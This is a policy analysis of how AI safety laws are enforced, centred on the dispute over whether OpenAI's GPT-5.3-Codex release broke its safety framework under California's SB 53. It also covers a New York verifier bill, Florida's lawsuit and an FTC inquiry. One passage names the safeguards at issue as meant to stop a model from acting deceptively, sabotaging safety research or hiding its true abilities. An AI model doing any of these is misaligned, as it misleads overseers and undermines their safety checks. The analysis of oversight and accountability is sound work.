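Within six weeks of California's law taking effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating it. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity under the company's safety framework. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards that the framework required. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) includes both sides' arguments.

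The safeguards are meant to stop a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its true abilities. The Midas Project interpreted a "High" cybersecurity rating as enough to require them. OpenAI replied that they were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently for extended periods. It had given this interpretation in the safety report that accompanied the model.

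OpenAI accepted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said the report had clarified what it meant. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the wording did not look ambiguous to him, and that OpenAI seemed to be trying to avoid admitting it had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release.

The two sides also disagreed about the model's autonomy. OpenAI said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated long-range autonomy in proxy tests, and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. But the company had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and was still developing better tests. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI therefore could not prove its case, especially since an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

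If the Midas Project was right that the safeguards were missing, whether OpenAI broke its framework depends on both disagreements.

| Meaning of the framework | The model lacks long-range autonomy | The model has long-range autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| A "High" cyber rating is enough to require the safeguards | Broken | Broken |
| The safeguards are required only if the model also has long-range autonomy | Followed | Broken |

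OpenAI has to be right about both the wording and the model. Its critics need to be right about only one of them.

Proving that OpenAI made a false statement would be harder. The company said it was confident that it had complied with SB 53. Even if that statement was wrong, it could be exempt if OpenAI believed it and had reasonable grounds. An ambiguous framework helps with both conditions, because the company can point to a plausible reading under which it complied. The attorney general would probably need internal evidence, such as messages from before the release in which staff read the rule the way the Midas Project does.

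OpenAI's claim about autonomy is also cautiously worded. "Did not demonstrate" describes the results of particular tests, so the statement could be true even if the model has long-range autonomy. But under its own interpretation, OpenAI had complied only if the model lacked that ability, which the claim doesn't establish.

Under SB 53, the attorney general can also act against a developer for failing to comply with its published framework. This is a separate violation from making a false statement, and the good-faith exemption applies only to statements. A court would still have to decide what OpenAI's framework meant. If it adopted the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI could face a penalty for breaking the framework even if the company had honestly misread it.

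OpenAI could have avoided most of this by revising the framework before the release. California lets a large developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said this was partly why the alleged violation was "especially embarrassing". In his view, the law requires companies to do little more than adopt a safety plan of their choice, be honest about it and follow it until they change it.

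As worded, the 30-day rule might let a company change a commitment, release a model under the new terms and tell the public several weeks later. Requiring companies to publish the change before it takes effect would prevent that.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No public finding or lawsuit over the release appears to have followed by December 2026. That doesn't support the allegation, but it doesn't clear OpenAI either, because an investigation could be under way in private.

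### A proposal to check the statements themselves

Legislators could discourage ambiguity by requiring courts to read an unclear commitment against the developer that wrote it, as courts sometimes do with contracts. Developers would then have a reason to define their terms before a release, though they might also promise less.

A bill introduced in the New York State Assembly (2026) in July would instead have an outsider look for unclear commitments every year. Each large developer would hire a third-party verifier to report on four matters:

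- whether the company followed its framework
- where the framework needs more clarity or detail for anyone to judge compliance
- whether the company's redactions were lawful
- whether its statements about catastrophic risk, or about its compliance, were inconsistent with the verifier's findings.

A verifier reviewing OpenAI's framework under this system might have noticed the disputed wording before it affected a release. Checking statements would also go further than the Illinois audits, because it would compare a company's public statements with what an outsider found.

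Verifiers would see unredacted versions of the published documents and any other material reasonably necessary for the work. They would publish a summary within 60 days of completing the report, and the attorney general could inspect the full version on request. Developers would choose and pay the verifier but could not make payment depend on the result. From 2029, they could choose only state-accredited verifiers.

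The verifier would still focus mainly on the framework, so it might lack the time or access to test a claim about biological weapons from scratch. The bill went to a committee when it was introduced and would need to pass both chambers to become law.

### Consumer-protection law

General laws against deceptive business practices apply to a much wider range of safety claims. They can cover harms far below the 50-casualty threshold and companies of any size.

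On June 1, 2026, Florida sued several OpenAI companies and Altman personally under its Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe, trustworthy and reliable, including to families with teenagers, although the product was unreliable and had contributed to suicides and mass shootings. The state also claims the product is a public nuisance. It is seeking damages and a court order to stop the alleged practices, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*.

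Florida still has to prove these allegations. The marketing claims in the complaint are also quite different from a finding that a model is below a capability threshold. For example, the complaint quotes OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission", a statement of values that would be difficult to prove false. A specific assurance to parents about what ChatGPT does when a teenager uses it would be easier to compare with the product's behaviour.

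The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law nationally, is also examining Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. Reuters reported on September 30, 2026, that an FTC official had confirmed the inquiry. The inquiry is not a finding that any of them broke the law.

The FTC's usual approach to advertising would suit many safety claims. The FTC expects a company to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it, so the agency can act against an unsupported claim without proving it false. A developer that advertised its safeguards as withstanding 99% of attacks would need to have evidence for that figure when it made the claim. The approach would help less with a vague claim such as "our most robust safeguards to date".

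The FTC often responds to a company's first deceptive claim by seeking an order against the company, and it can pursue fines if the company violates that order. This resembles graduated sanctions, but a company risks little the first time it deceives. The agency's authority also concerns commercial conduct, which a technical finding on page 150 of a system card fits less clearly than an advertisement does, even if the finding matters far more.

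### Assessments of the state laws

Two think tank assessments of the state laws, both published in autumn 2026, support making developers disclose more. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a critical first step but puts more emphasis on what California still has to build.

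They describe the law as relying on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies the means to verify what the companies say. Much depends on how California applies the law, including how detailed frameworks must be and which companies the law should cover. They also want California to strengthen the network of organisations that can evaluate models, and to ensure that the state receives enough information about serious incidents.

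Several people involved in the report have since joined organisations with a stake in the law. One author has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives incident reports, and a member of the advisory group now works at OpenAI. Readers should know about these connections, although the range of employers makes a bias towards any one of them less likely.

The Codex dispute supports part of each assessment. The Midas Project could make a specific accusation only because OpenAI's framework and its safety report were both public. Without them, outsiders might not have known that the rule existed. But disclosure alone did not settle what the rule meant or whether the model had the ability in question. California now has the trust part of the approach in place, but much less of the verification part.

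### Penalties so far and the possibility of federal override

By December 2026, no government appears to have penalized anyone for a false statement about a frontier model's catastrophic risks. Governments had had little opportunity to do so, because California's ban was less than a year old, the Commission had been able to issue fines for about four months, and New York's law had not taken effect. The absence of penalties is therefore weak evidence about how truthful developers have been, and it does not show that the laws will fail.

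Congress could replace the state laws with a national standard before courts have settled what those laws mean, and SB 53 expressly gives way to any federal law that does so. In July 2025, the Senate defeated an attempt to restrict states from regulating AI (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), but the Trump administration has continued to promote a single federal law in place of differing state ones. When Singer and colleagues published their report in November 2026, California was still implementing SB 53 and the federal government was considering how to handle similar questions.

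California and New York allow their agencies to accept federal incident reports in place of state ones if the federal standard is at least roughly as strict, but neither has a similar arrangement for false statements. If Congress overrode the state laws without enacting its own ban on false safety statements, the main remaining restriction might be general consumer-protection law, which was not designed for disputes over capability thresholds.
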